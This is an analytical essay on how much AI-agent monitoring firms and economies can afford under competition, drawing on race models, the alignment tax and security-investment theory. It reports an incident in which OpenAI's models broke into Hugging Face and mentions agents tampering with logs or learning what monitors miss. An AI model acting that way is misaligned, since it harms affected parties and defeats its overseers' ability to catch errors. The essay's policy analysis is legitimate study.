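# How much monitoring of AI an economy can pay for before competition cuts it

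## What monitoring costs and when a firm keeps paying

AI agents are programs that use large AI models to carry out tasks over many steps. They write and run code, send messages and move files, often with nobody watching each step. Monitoring means checking what agents do, as they work or afterward, so that someone can catch and stop misconduct or error. Companies monitor their human staff for the same reason, and both kinds of monitoring take money and time that could have gone into the product.

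Suppose two firms sell the same AI bookkeeping service and pay the same for chips and electricity. One also runs a second AI model that reads everything the bookkeeping agent does, sends doubtful cases to a person, and halts the agent if that person cannot resolve them. The other firm monitors much less. Its service is a little cheaper and faster, and on most days its customers notice no difference in the books. Monitoring erodes if the careful firm cuts back because of its rival's advantage. How large the cost of monitoring can grow before that happens depends on what the cost consists of and what the firm gets in return.

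### Where the cost comes from

Computing is the easiest cost to count. The monitor is usually an AI model too, so it needs chips to run on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the monitor's computing use at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, which is the computing power a trained model uses when it runs.

Human review costs wages, and the bill grows with the number of decisions referred to a person. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates the total as the agent's unit cost for every decision plus the extra cost of each referral. If the agent's decision costs one cent and a referred decision costs $2, then a thousand decisions with fifty referrals cost about $110, of which $100 is for the fifty referred decisions. A firm that wants to save money will refer fewer decisions, and more of the agent's errors will get through.

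Paying reviewers does not guarantee that they check the work. Agents can produce work faster than people can check it, and according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), reviewers then trust the output too much, tire of repeated approval requests, and start approving by reflex. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reading finished outputs misses errors, so people have to supervise while the agent works, and that thorough testing beforehand costs more than most deployers can justify. Rich firms may not feel these pressures yet. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 software developers, money and computing costs had little effect on how the developers oversaw their agents. But most of them worked at well-resourced technology firms, 12 at the same one, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks.

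Delay can cost more than either. In August 2026, OpenAI had just paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Much of that time went into sealing off research computers, so only part of it counts as a cost of monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that a month earlier the company had withdrawn staff access to a long-running model and added monitoring before it restored limited use. Monitoring can also cause shorter pauses. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work.

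Monitoring can also make the product worse. The software vendor CloudZero warns that safety monitoring on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can stop a flagged task, and that the filters sometimes flag harmless work. More broadly, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that oversight can undermine the main reason for buying an agent, which is that it works alone.

Investigation adds to the cost. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI began a forensic inquiry with Hugging Face, and state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve a wide range of records, as City & State PA (2026) reported. Such work is easy to count twice, because following up alarms is a cost of monitoring, while cleaning up after an incident is part of the loss that monitoring is supposed to prevent.

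### The safety tax

Monitoring a model and training it to behave well are both part of what AI researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax, which is what a developer gives up by building and running an AI system safely rather than unsafely. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* notes that the word "tax" can mislead, because it covers developers' time, extra computing and weaker performance as well as money. By January 2023, Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, had divided the tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

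A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. Leike measures it by the extra inference compute the safer model needs to get back to the same performance. If it must always answer twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. (Leike also gives the case of four answers on a tenth of tasks and calls it 40%. Counting only the three extra answers, as the 100% figure does, makes it 30%.)

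A development tax is the effort and expense of making a model safe in the first place. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike roughly guessed that this tax was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the underlying model. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size.

A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a trained model into a sufficiently aligned one. Leike put it at about nine months for GPT-3, and at three months once OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

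Building a monitor is a development cost, which a firm can spread over more sales as it grows. Running the monitor acts like a performance tax because the firm pays for it on every task, so growth alone doesn't reduce the cost per task. Pauses and reviews before release also add time.

### Why the base matters

Monitoring overhead is the cost of monitoring as a share of the computing being monitored, a firm's total costs, its wage bill, or national output. The percentage means almost nothing unless the base is stated. In Leike's example, if the computing for automated safety research comes to 1% of a new model's development cost, a 1,000% overhead on that research raises it to only 11% of the development cost.

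The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's products brought in $6 billion between August and December 2025 and used $4 billion of inference compute. If monitoring added 10% to the cost of the inference it covered, monitoring all of it would have cost 6.7% of revenue, and monitoring a fifth of it would have cost 1.3%.

The share of revenue that monitoring takes also depends on how much a company earns for each dollar it spends on computing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports from the company's share-offering document that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in computing costs in the second quarter of 2026. A monitoring overhead of 10% on all that computing would have taken 4.8% of revenue. Two quarters earlier, when Anthropic earned 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, the same overhead would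 have taken about 15%. OpenAI's August statement doesn't give the share of its total computing that the company monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate its monitoring overhead as a share of revenue.

### A rule for when a firm keeps monitoring

A firm that sets out only to make money can compare two courses. If it monitors, it pays the cost, m, and collects whatever extra its customers will pay for a monitored service, v. If it skips monitoring, it saves m and loses v. Its chance of a costly incident is also higher, by an amount r, and it bears a loss L if the incident happens. And there is a chance q that someone catches it skipping, in which case it pays a penalty F. So the firm keeps monitoring as long as

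m ≤ rL + qF + v

The right-hand side follows the usual account of why companies make safe products. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) name three sources of incentive: market forces, liability law and regulation. Customers' willingness to pay is v. L includes liability, as well as damage to the firm itself and its lost reputation. Regulation is mostly qF. Multiplying q by F follows Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), in which a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters roughly as much as a certain payment of $100.

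In an invented example, monitoring lowers the chance of an incident by one percentage point, and the firm's share of the loss from an incident would be $50 per $100 of revenue.

| Term | First case | Twice the chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided loss, rL | 1% of $50 = $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Expected penalty, qF | 10% of $10 = $1.00 | 20% of $10 = $2.00 |
| Extra paid by customers, v | $0.25 | $0.25 |
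| Total | $1.75 | $2.75 |
| Cost of monitoring, m | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| What the firm does | Cuts monitoring | Keeps monitoring |

The firm in the first case is only 25 cents short. A 12.5% chance of detection would close the gap, and so would a monitor that cost an eighth less, or customers who paid 50 cents extra.

In theory, doubling the fine deters as well as doubling the chance of being caught, and it is cheaper for the state, which has to pay for inspections. But Stigler pointed out that if small offenses carry the same punishment as large ones, nothing deters an offender from committing the large one. If the fine for a gap in its records would already ruin a firm, the firm has no further reason to keep the monitor on.

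Firms rarely have to choose between monitoring everything and monitoring nothing, so the rule applies to each check separately. By the formula in *The Stochastic Gap*, referring a decision to a human is worth the cost if the chance that the agent is wrong, multiplied by the cost of the error, exceeds the extra cost of the human. This assumes that the human gets it right. If the human adds $2 and an error costs the firm $50, it pays to refer only decisions with an error chance above 4%. If monitoring erodes, this threshold may well rise gradually while the monitor keeps running.

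The rule simplifies in two ways. First, a firm acts on what it believes about r and q, and Askell and colleagues point out that a company too confident in its own system will spend too little on safety. Second, the rule counts only profit, which they treat as a kind of worst case rather than a plausible description. Some firms have other duties in writing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Such a firm might choose to cover the missing 25 cents, but it would still have to find the money.

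### Losses that fall on other people

L is only the part of the loss that the firm bears. Suppose the incident in the example would do $500 of damage, $450 of it to people outside the firm (an external cost). Monitoring then prevents $5.00 of expected harm for $2.00, which is worthwhile for society as a whole. But the firm cuts the monitoring because it counts only 50 cents of that benefit.

Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people who bought it. They expect AI to cause many harms of this kind, some too diffuse to pin on any one company and some too large for a company or its insurer to pay for. Harms too large to pay for put a ceiling on L, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. Beyond that point, a worse disaster gives the firm no more reason to take care. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could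 pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and no company could pay for more than a small fraction of such a loss. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the document has little about the risks to everyone else. That is unsurprising in a document written for investors, but L also leaves out any harm to others that the firm doesn't pay for.

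Courts can make a firm bear some of the external cost. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (Deccan Chronicle, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If California wins, L goes up for OpenAI and probably for any other developer that fears a similar suit.

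### What an economy can afford and what one firm can bear

Spending on monitoring has two limits, which people often confuse. The first is the share of its output that an economy can afford to spend on checking. This depends on what people are willing to give up, and Stigler was describing this limit when he wrote that a society aims for the degree of compliance it "believes it can afford". Economies already employ a good deal of guard labor, meaning work that protects property and enforces rules and work discipline. The second limit is how much more one firm can afford to spend on checking than a rival does.

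If both bookkeeping firms pay $2 per $100 of revenue for monitoring, prices rise by about 2% and customers have nowhere cheaper to go. If only one pays, it has to charge more than its rival or earn less. Tully puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the first half of 2026 at 10%, so absorbing a cost of that size alone would have taken a fifth of its margin. The company has little slack elsewhere. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while the company must keep paying for computing.

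In the post, Leike wrote that even a 10% performance tax "might be prohibitive" in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through its API can easily switch to another. For automated safety research, which does not have to win customers, Leike thought a tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable.

The rule accounts for this gap in m, which has to include the sales a firm loses by being more expensive or slower than its rivals. That part of m disappears once every rival bears the same cost. A large overhead that all firms bear can therefore last longer than a small one that only one firm bears, and high national spending on guarding and supervision does not prove that any one company could afford to match it on its own.

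Those who expect competition to remove monitoring unless every rival must pay for it think that rL, the losses a firm avoids, and v, the customers it wins, are too small to cover the cost, so they rely on qF. Those who expect firms to pay in their own interest emphasize rL and v. Those who expect automated monitoring to be cheap think m will fall far enough for modest incentives to cover it.

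## The view that competition removes monitoring unless every rival must pay

On this view, competition can remove monitoring even if the managers of every AI company sincerely want to watch what their systems do, because a company that pays for checks while its rivals don't will fall behind. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they all kept up their precautions, but each expects to do better by dropping its own. Once they have all done so, they rank roughly as they did before, but their systems are more dangerous.

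Researchers have built several formal models of this argument, which differ on why firms cut monitoring. A firm may fear losing a race, or it may expect someone else to bear the damage.

### A race that rewards the less careful team

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

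A team gets 1 if it builds an AI that works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival builds one that works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams can be closed by skipping precautions. If the strongest team keeps all its precautions and the weakest drops all of its own, the weakest draws level when µ = 1 but closes only a tenth of the gap when µ = 10.

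The simplest case is one where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, which the authors thought was close to the state of AI research in 2013. If a team trims its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its victory is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

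s = µ / (en)

or at full safety if µ is at least en. Adding a team lowers s because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from making its own victory dangerous, while the gain from trimming stays the same. Enmity lowers s because it makes losing worse.

With µ = 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
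|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that knows it is weak gambles by cutting precautions. When everyone knows where everyone stands, the leading team always wins, but its safety is limited to its lead divided by e. If the second team is level with the leader, the leader takes no precautions.

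Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner among five teams is seldom weak. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The table looks bleak partly because precautions set a team back a long way when µ = 1. In the case without information, teams keep every precaution as long as dropping all of them would close no more than 1/(en) of the widest possible gap in capability. That limit is a fifth of the gap for five teams at full enmity, and the whole gap for two teams at half enmity. So a race can eliminate monitoring that sets teams back a lot without affecting monitoring that sets them back only a little. The model doesn't include prices or chips, though, so a fifth of a capability gap can't be converted into a monitoring overhead.

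### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of intellectual work at or above the human level. Each firm divides a budget of money and computing between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of arriving first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. The paper assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI could be disastrous for everyone, including the firms that lost.

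If more firms share the same total resources in an industry, they spend more of the total on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Monitoring that doesn't speed up development would have to be paid for from the smaller safety budget.

The expected value of reaching AGI also depends on the number of firms, and turns from positive to negative above a critical number. Firms race even when it is negative. Dziuda explained why in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so dropping out protects nobody, while staying in gives the firm a chance of winning.

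Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, the extra resources can lower the risk because developers put some of them into safety, while above it they raise the risk. A limit on computing, even one meant to improve safety, could therefore reduce safety work in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. The authors also find that binding commitments and a cautious public project can help in some environments. A regulator would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number. That presumably depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which experts dispute.

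The model could also explain why AI companies ask for regulation while they spend billions on the race. Bueno de Mesquita said they may want rules because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety".

### Work that people cannot afford to check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) starts from the price of human attention and compares two costs for every task in the economy.

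The cost of automating a task falls as computing and recorded knowledge grow. In the simplest version of the model it is i/K, where i is the difficulty of the task and K is the effective amount of computing, so ten times the computing cuts the cost to a tenth. The cost of having a person check the result is

wage × time until errors show / experience of the checker

A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment can take years to show, and the person who approved it is answerable all that time. Extra computing doesn't directly change any of these three quantities. Experience makes a checker faster, but if experts' pay rises faster than their speed, hiring a more experienced checker makes each check more expensive.

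A firm automates a task if the agent costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to check the task if checking costs less than its verification budget, B, the most it will pay to check that task. Tasks that meet both conditions make up the verifiable share. Tasks that agents can do cheaply but people can't afford to check fall into what the authors call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

Say that agents can cheaply do 40 of 100 equally common tasks, and people can afford to check 30 of those. The verifiable share is 30%. Then computing gets cheaper, agents can do 80 of the tasks, and people can afford to check 45. The verifiable share has risen to 45%, yet the number of unchecked tasks has risen from 10 to 35. (When Catalini and colleagues calculate the harm, they take the share of automated tasks only, and measured that way it falls from 75% to 56%.)

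They estimate the harm by multiplying the amount of unchecked work by how far the agents depart from what people wanted. If that departure is 10%, the harm in the example grows from the equivalent of 1 task to 3.5. Much of this harm stays hidden at first because the work passes automated tests. One of their examples is code that passes every functional test but contains a security hole that nobody notices until something triggers it.

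They also expect checking to get harder over time. People learn to check work by doing junior work, which agents are taking over. When experts check an agent, their corrections become training data, which makes more tasks cheap to automate.

A firm could leave the uncheckable tasks to people. The paper argues that it usually won't, because it saves money on automation right away and bears only part of the later damage. In the paper's model, the firm chooses the monitoring budget that minimizes the cost of checking plus ℓ times the harm, where ℓ is the price it pays for each unit of harm through lawsuits, insurance or lost reputation. As ℓ approaches zero, the budget falls to the lowest feasible level. Each firm also has a reason to let others check first, since the tools and precedents from one firm's checking make checking cheaper for everyone. Customers won't pay more for checked work if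 they can't tell it from unchecked work.

Much of the monitoring would disappear even without competition, since a monopolist that paid nothing for the harm it caused would skip the checks too. Competition adds pressure on a firm that would like to check anyway, because rivals that skip the checks can sell for less.

The argument also depends on people doing the checking. If one AI system can check another, the cost of checking falls along with the cost of computing. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to try this, and they warn that a checker built like the agent it checks will miss the same errors, so checking will seem to improve while safety gets worse. But they assume, without measuring it, that the penalty for shared errors is large. If it is small, the bottleneck of human checking would matter much less.

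### Making every rival pay

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. These pressures raise the "bottom" to a level of safety that regulators and customers accept.

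For AI, they look to cooperation as well. Companies are more likely to cooperate on precautions if they trust one another and all gain from doing so. It also helps if a company loses little when a rival cheats, gains little by cheating itself, and suffers along with the rest when everyone cheats. Trust is hard to establish with monitoring because one company can't see whether another has its monitor switched on. This is a good reason for their proposal that developers open more of their work to oversight. Companies that agreed on a minimum safety standard could still compete on everything else.

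To raise ℓ, Catalini and colleagues suggest requiring companies that run commercial agents above a set level of autonomy to carry liability insurance or hold capital in proportion to the possible harm. Insurers can't price that risk without standard incident reports and records they can audit, so governments would have to require those first. Catalini and colleagues concede that even then, private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that only liability can halt the race, and derives how much of it a developer must face before waiting becomes worthwhile again.

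Liability would help even in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, where teams cut safety for fear of losing. In their model, the team that causes a disaster suffers no more than the bystanders do. If that team also has to pay a penalty, d, the formula for the case without information becomes

s = (d + µ(1 + d)/n) / (e + d)

With five teams, full enmity and µ = 1, a penalty as large as the prize raises safety from 0.2 to 0.7. But the penalty would be hard to collect, because a company can't pay more than it has, and after a catastrophe there may be no court to make it pay.

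A rule can avoid that problem by applying before any harm occurs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen proposed that AI companies publicly report how they use their computing power. A company would log every job, with details such as who started it and which chips and data it used. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then sort the jobs into capabilities research, which makes AI more capable, and everything else. Research that improves both capability and safety would count as capabilities research. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of a random sample of the projects it had not classified as capabilities research. A third party would audit the disclosure.

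In their illustration, a company without any limit spends 66% of its computing on capabilities research. With pacing, it spends 20% on capabilities research and 51% on serving customers. They would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that a company publishes under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. As soon as possible, they would move the disclosures to documents that carry real liability for false statements, such as financial reports.

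Dean and Larsen's main aim is to slow the race, but a limit would also reduce what a company gains by cutting monitoring. Once the company has used up its allowance for capabilities research, it can't use the chips freed by switching off a monitor to speed up that research. It could still use them to serve more customers, so some of the pressure to cut monitoring would remain. The log would also record which jobs each monitor watches, so an auditor could work out how much of a company's computing is monitored. OpenAI's August statement didn't include that figure.

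Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would work once companies had a strong reason to cheat. A company might use computing outside its own accounts or label capabilities research as something else, and staff might hide work from their own managers. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might really be using 26%.

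The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, begins with a simpler option, a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to run models instead of developing them. Catalini and colleagues think trying to slow automation is futile, given the incentives of firms and nations. They would let it continue and make firms pay for the risk. Both groups agree that a rule must bind every rival, but they disagree about what it should require.

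### Which monitoring competition erodes

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, makes the narrower claim that competition erodes only the safety a company would want beyond what improves its performance. Competition rewards the safety that helps a company win.

A company under pressure would probably keep monitoring that customers value and cut back monitoring that does little for sales this quarter. Customers would notice if a bookkeeping agent lost the monitor that catches wrong invoices, but not if the company stopped checking whether agents in its own research lab were tampering with their logs. Protecting customers and protecting outsiders are often hard to separate, however. If one system reads everything an agent does, it may do both at no extra cost. Monitoring is most at risk of being cut where protecting outsiders needs separate staff or computing, or adds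 delays.

Dafoe treats competitive pressure as how much a little more effort improves a company's chance of winning. Pressure is greatest between close rivals. It is low for a company far ahead or far behind, and where winning is mostly luck. In the no-information version of the 2013 race model, this amount is 1/µ, so a large µ protects safety. Dafoe adds that pressure can lead a company to accept more risk even if only the company itself would suffer. A rule that makes companies pay for harm to others therefore doesn't remove all of the erosion of safety.

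Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms release AI too early if being first brings an advantage, and that this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But competition can also slow firms down, because a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense. Askell and colleagues assume that the first mover has at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that this may be wrong and cite research arguing that late movers often do better.

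If being first turns out to be worth little, companies have less reason to skip a review that delays a release. This does much less to protect monitoring that costs money on every task, because a cheaper rival keeps its price advantage whether or not companies are racing to release first.

The claim that every rival must pay is also stronger than the race models support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower and safer course. Its rivals then have less to fear from caution and should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. But the commitment has to be credible, and rivals know that a company can promise to monitor and then quietly cut the budget a year later.

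### Rivals outside the rule's reach

A government can bind only the companies it has power over. Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can generally move to another country easily, so a national rule might lead governments to compete over regulation instead of making development safer, though they also cite earlier work suggesting that such competition can raise standards. Governments also compete over AI itself, and Catalini and colleagues model a country that values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows a country down, pausing for it makes the country less secure even if nothing has gone wrong, and both sides let safety fall to the minimum they can tolerate.

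In the race model, a safety rule can still remove much of the risk when one rival is outside it. With five teams, full enmity, µ = 1 and no information, the chance of disaster is 80% without a rule. Suppose a rule holds four of the teams to a safety level of 0.8 and leaves the fifth free. Armstrong and colleagues don't work through this case, but their assumptions are enough to solve it. The free team does best with a safety level of about 0.5, and wins about half the time. The chance of disaster falls to about 35%, compared with 20% if the rule covered all five teams.

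The free team takes more care than it did before the rule, because its rivals have slowed down and it can now beat them without dropping most of its precautions. The four teams under the rule also gain, because although each wins less often, its AI is four times as likely to work if it wins.

This result depends on the free team fearing a disaster as much as everyone else does. A foreign company that sells bookkeeping agents may not. If any damage falls on strangers who can't sue, the company keeps its price advantage and has no reason to become more careful when its rivals do. Gaps in coverage therefore do the most harm to monitoring that protects outsiders from ordinary commercial products.

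Governments can close part of that gap by applying the rule where a service is sold, wherever its developer is based. Catalini and colleagues propose that democracies jointly make access to their markets depend on verifiable safety standards, and restrict uncertified agent services at the border. Tamper-proof records of which model ran and what it did would let officials check a foreign seller without relying on assurances from the seller's government. All sellers in those markets would then bear the cost.

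In other markets, the unmonitored service would still be cheaper. A border check would also miss a model that a foreign developer uses only for its own research. The audits that Dean and Larsen propose would cover computing for internal research, but only at companies that let the auditor in.

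## The view that firms will pay for monitoring in their own interest

A company that lets an AI agent pay its bills has reasons to monitor the agent even without outside audits. If the agent pays a forged invoice or deletes customer records, the company is the first to lose money. Some researchers therefore expect firms to keep paying for monitoring even if no rule requires all their rivals to do the same. They think poorly controlled AI costs its owner so much that competition will favor firms that control it well.

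### Control as ordinary business

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is a separate, highly autonomous species. They argue that poorly controlled AI is bad for business, and that controlling AI will make up much of people's work.

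One of their reasons is that AI systems become capable faster than they become reliable. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described tests of models that three leading developers had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent counted as reliable if it behaved consistently, coped with small changes in its surroundings, could tell whether it had succeeded, and failed in ways that people could repair.

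An agent's consistency affects the cost of monitoring it. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks. If it always succeeds on the same 70%, a firm can give it only those tasks and check few of them, but if every task has a 30% chance of failing, the firm has to check them all. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between these two cases.

Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can't be general-purpose, work where the stakes are high, and run without people all at once, so a firm has to give up one of the three. Many companies that rushed to automate are now discovering the costs, which can include legal liability when an agent deletes live data.

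Software development shows how human work might shift toward controlling AI. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of the job. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, maintaining and understanding the result well enough to take responsibility for it. Agents speed up the coding, but the other work may be growing. Narayanan compares the people who do this other work to crane operators, who let the machine do the lifting but control it.

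The main historical example is electricity. Factory owners first tried putting electric generators where their steam engines had been, which didn't work well. Rearranging factories around the assembly line took 40 years and involved new ways of training and hiring workers, as well as new labor laws. If AI spreads as slowly, firms will have time to learn what control costs. But the example doesn't show that factory owners paid for safety because it was good business, and the labor laws suggest that some of the change needed outside pressure.

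Self-driving cars are a closer parallel. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that the victim received a settlement of roughly $10 million, that California regulators fined Cruise for not being fully truthful about the accident, and that GM closed the company in December 2024. The accident may not have been the only reason for the closure, but it shows how expensive a safety failure can be. But much of that expense came from liability law and a regulator rather than from customers choosing a safer taxi.

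Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on more than customers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they list malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation among the things that stop doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. So a doctor who is careful out of self-interest is responding partly to those rules.

The guide also makes the stronger claim that controlling AI without first aligning it, by limiting what it can do whatever its goals are, "doesn't even seem particularly hard". OpenAI's experience counts against this. Few companies have more money or expertise to devote to control than OpenAI, yet its models broke into Hugging Face ten months later.

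Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In July 2026, Narayanan still defended the thesis "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. That November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called for a broad set of defenses, of which alignment is only one, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider resilience the most neglected defense and want it to become central.

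### How much prevention a loss can justify

Even a firm that bears every loss its agents cause should spend less than the expected loss on preventing it. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) calculate how much a firm should spend on protecting information, and their reasoning also applies to monitoring.

If a firm spends nothing more on protection, its expected loss is the chance of a breach multiplied by the breach's cost. Spending more lowers that chance, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm should stop when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

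To find out where that point lies, Gordon and Loeb tried two families of formulas. In one, spending reduces the expected loss to

E / (1 + az)^b

where a and b measure how well the spending works, and b is at least 1. In the other, spending reduces the chance of a breach from p to p^(az + 1). For both families, the best outlay is always less than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. (This e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the enmity of the race model.)

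Suppose a breach would cost the bookkeeping firm $400,000 and has a 50% chance of happening this year, so E is $200,000. Take b = 1 and a = 1/100,000, so that spending $100,000 would halve the expected loss. The best outlay is then

z = $100,000 × (√(E / $100,000) − 1) = $41,421

or 20.7% of the expected loss. It leaves $141,421 of expected loss, so protection and losses together cost about $182,800. If the firm spent $100,000, the two would add up to $200,000 and it would be no better off than with no protection at all.

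The same formula gives these results for other losses:

| Expected loss that the firm counts | Best outlay | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $150,000 | $22,474 | 15.0% |
| $200,000 | $41,421 | 20.7% |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | 25.0% |
| $800,000 | $182,843 | 22.9% |

If the 37% limit holds for AI agents, spending $2 per $100 of revenue on monitoring makes sense only if the firm would otherwise expect to lose at least $5.44 per $100. Spending $10 would make sense only if the expected loss were more than $27. Few firms could survive losses like that for long, so under these assumptions avoided losses alone would rarely justify spending 10% of revenue on monitoring.

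In the second family, with a $400,000 loss and the same value of a, a firm does best to spend nothing if the chance of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. Systems that are very likely to be breached cost too much to fix, so a firm acting in its own interest might leave its least controllable agents unmonitored. It could also stop using them, but the model doesn't include that choice.

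Other formulas allow much higher spending. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit applied to every formula that met their basic conditions, and Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, proved that it doesn't. In Willemson's examples, spending an amount B removes the threat completely, and spending less leaves an expected loss of

E × (1 − z/B)^k

As k falls toward 2, the best amount to spend can approach 50% of the expected loss. With a small change, the formula meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions without lowering that figure. If one technical condition on the formula's smoothness is dropped, k can fall toward 1 and the best amount can approach 100%. For example, with k = 1.1 and an expected loss of $200,000, a firm's best choice could be to spend $157,000 on a threat that would cost $173,000 to remove.

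Spending goes so high in that example because each dollar removes almost as much risk as the one before. Monitoring could work similarly. If a firm runs a thousand equally risky agents, monitoring twice as many of them prevents about twice the loss. But most firms can guess which agents are riskiest and will monitor those first, so the extra benefit shrinks as coverage grows. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, mathematicians have since extended the 37% limit to many other formulas. The limit is a reasonable first guess for a firm that is adding to controls it already has, but it doesn't hold in every case.

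Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has some security and faces no new fixed costs. A firm that builds a monitor from scratch has fixed costs on top of the 37%. They also treat the threat as fixed, while an agent may learn what the monitor doesn't check. They exclude catastrophic losses because a firm would reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid one.

### Agents that divert computing

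Misbehaving agents can also cost their owner money without causing an accident, by wasting the computing power they run on. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices limit this waste.

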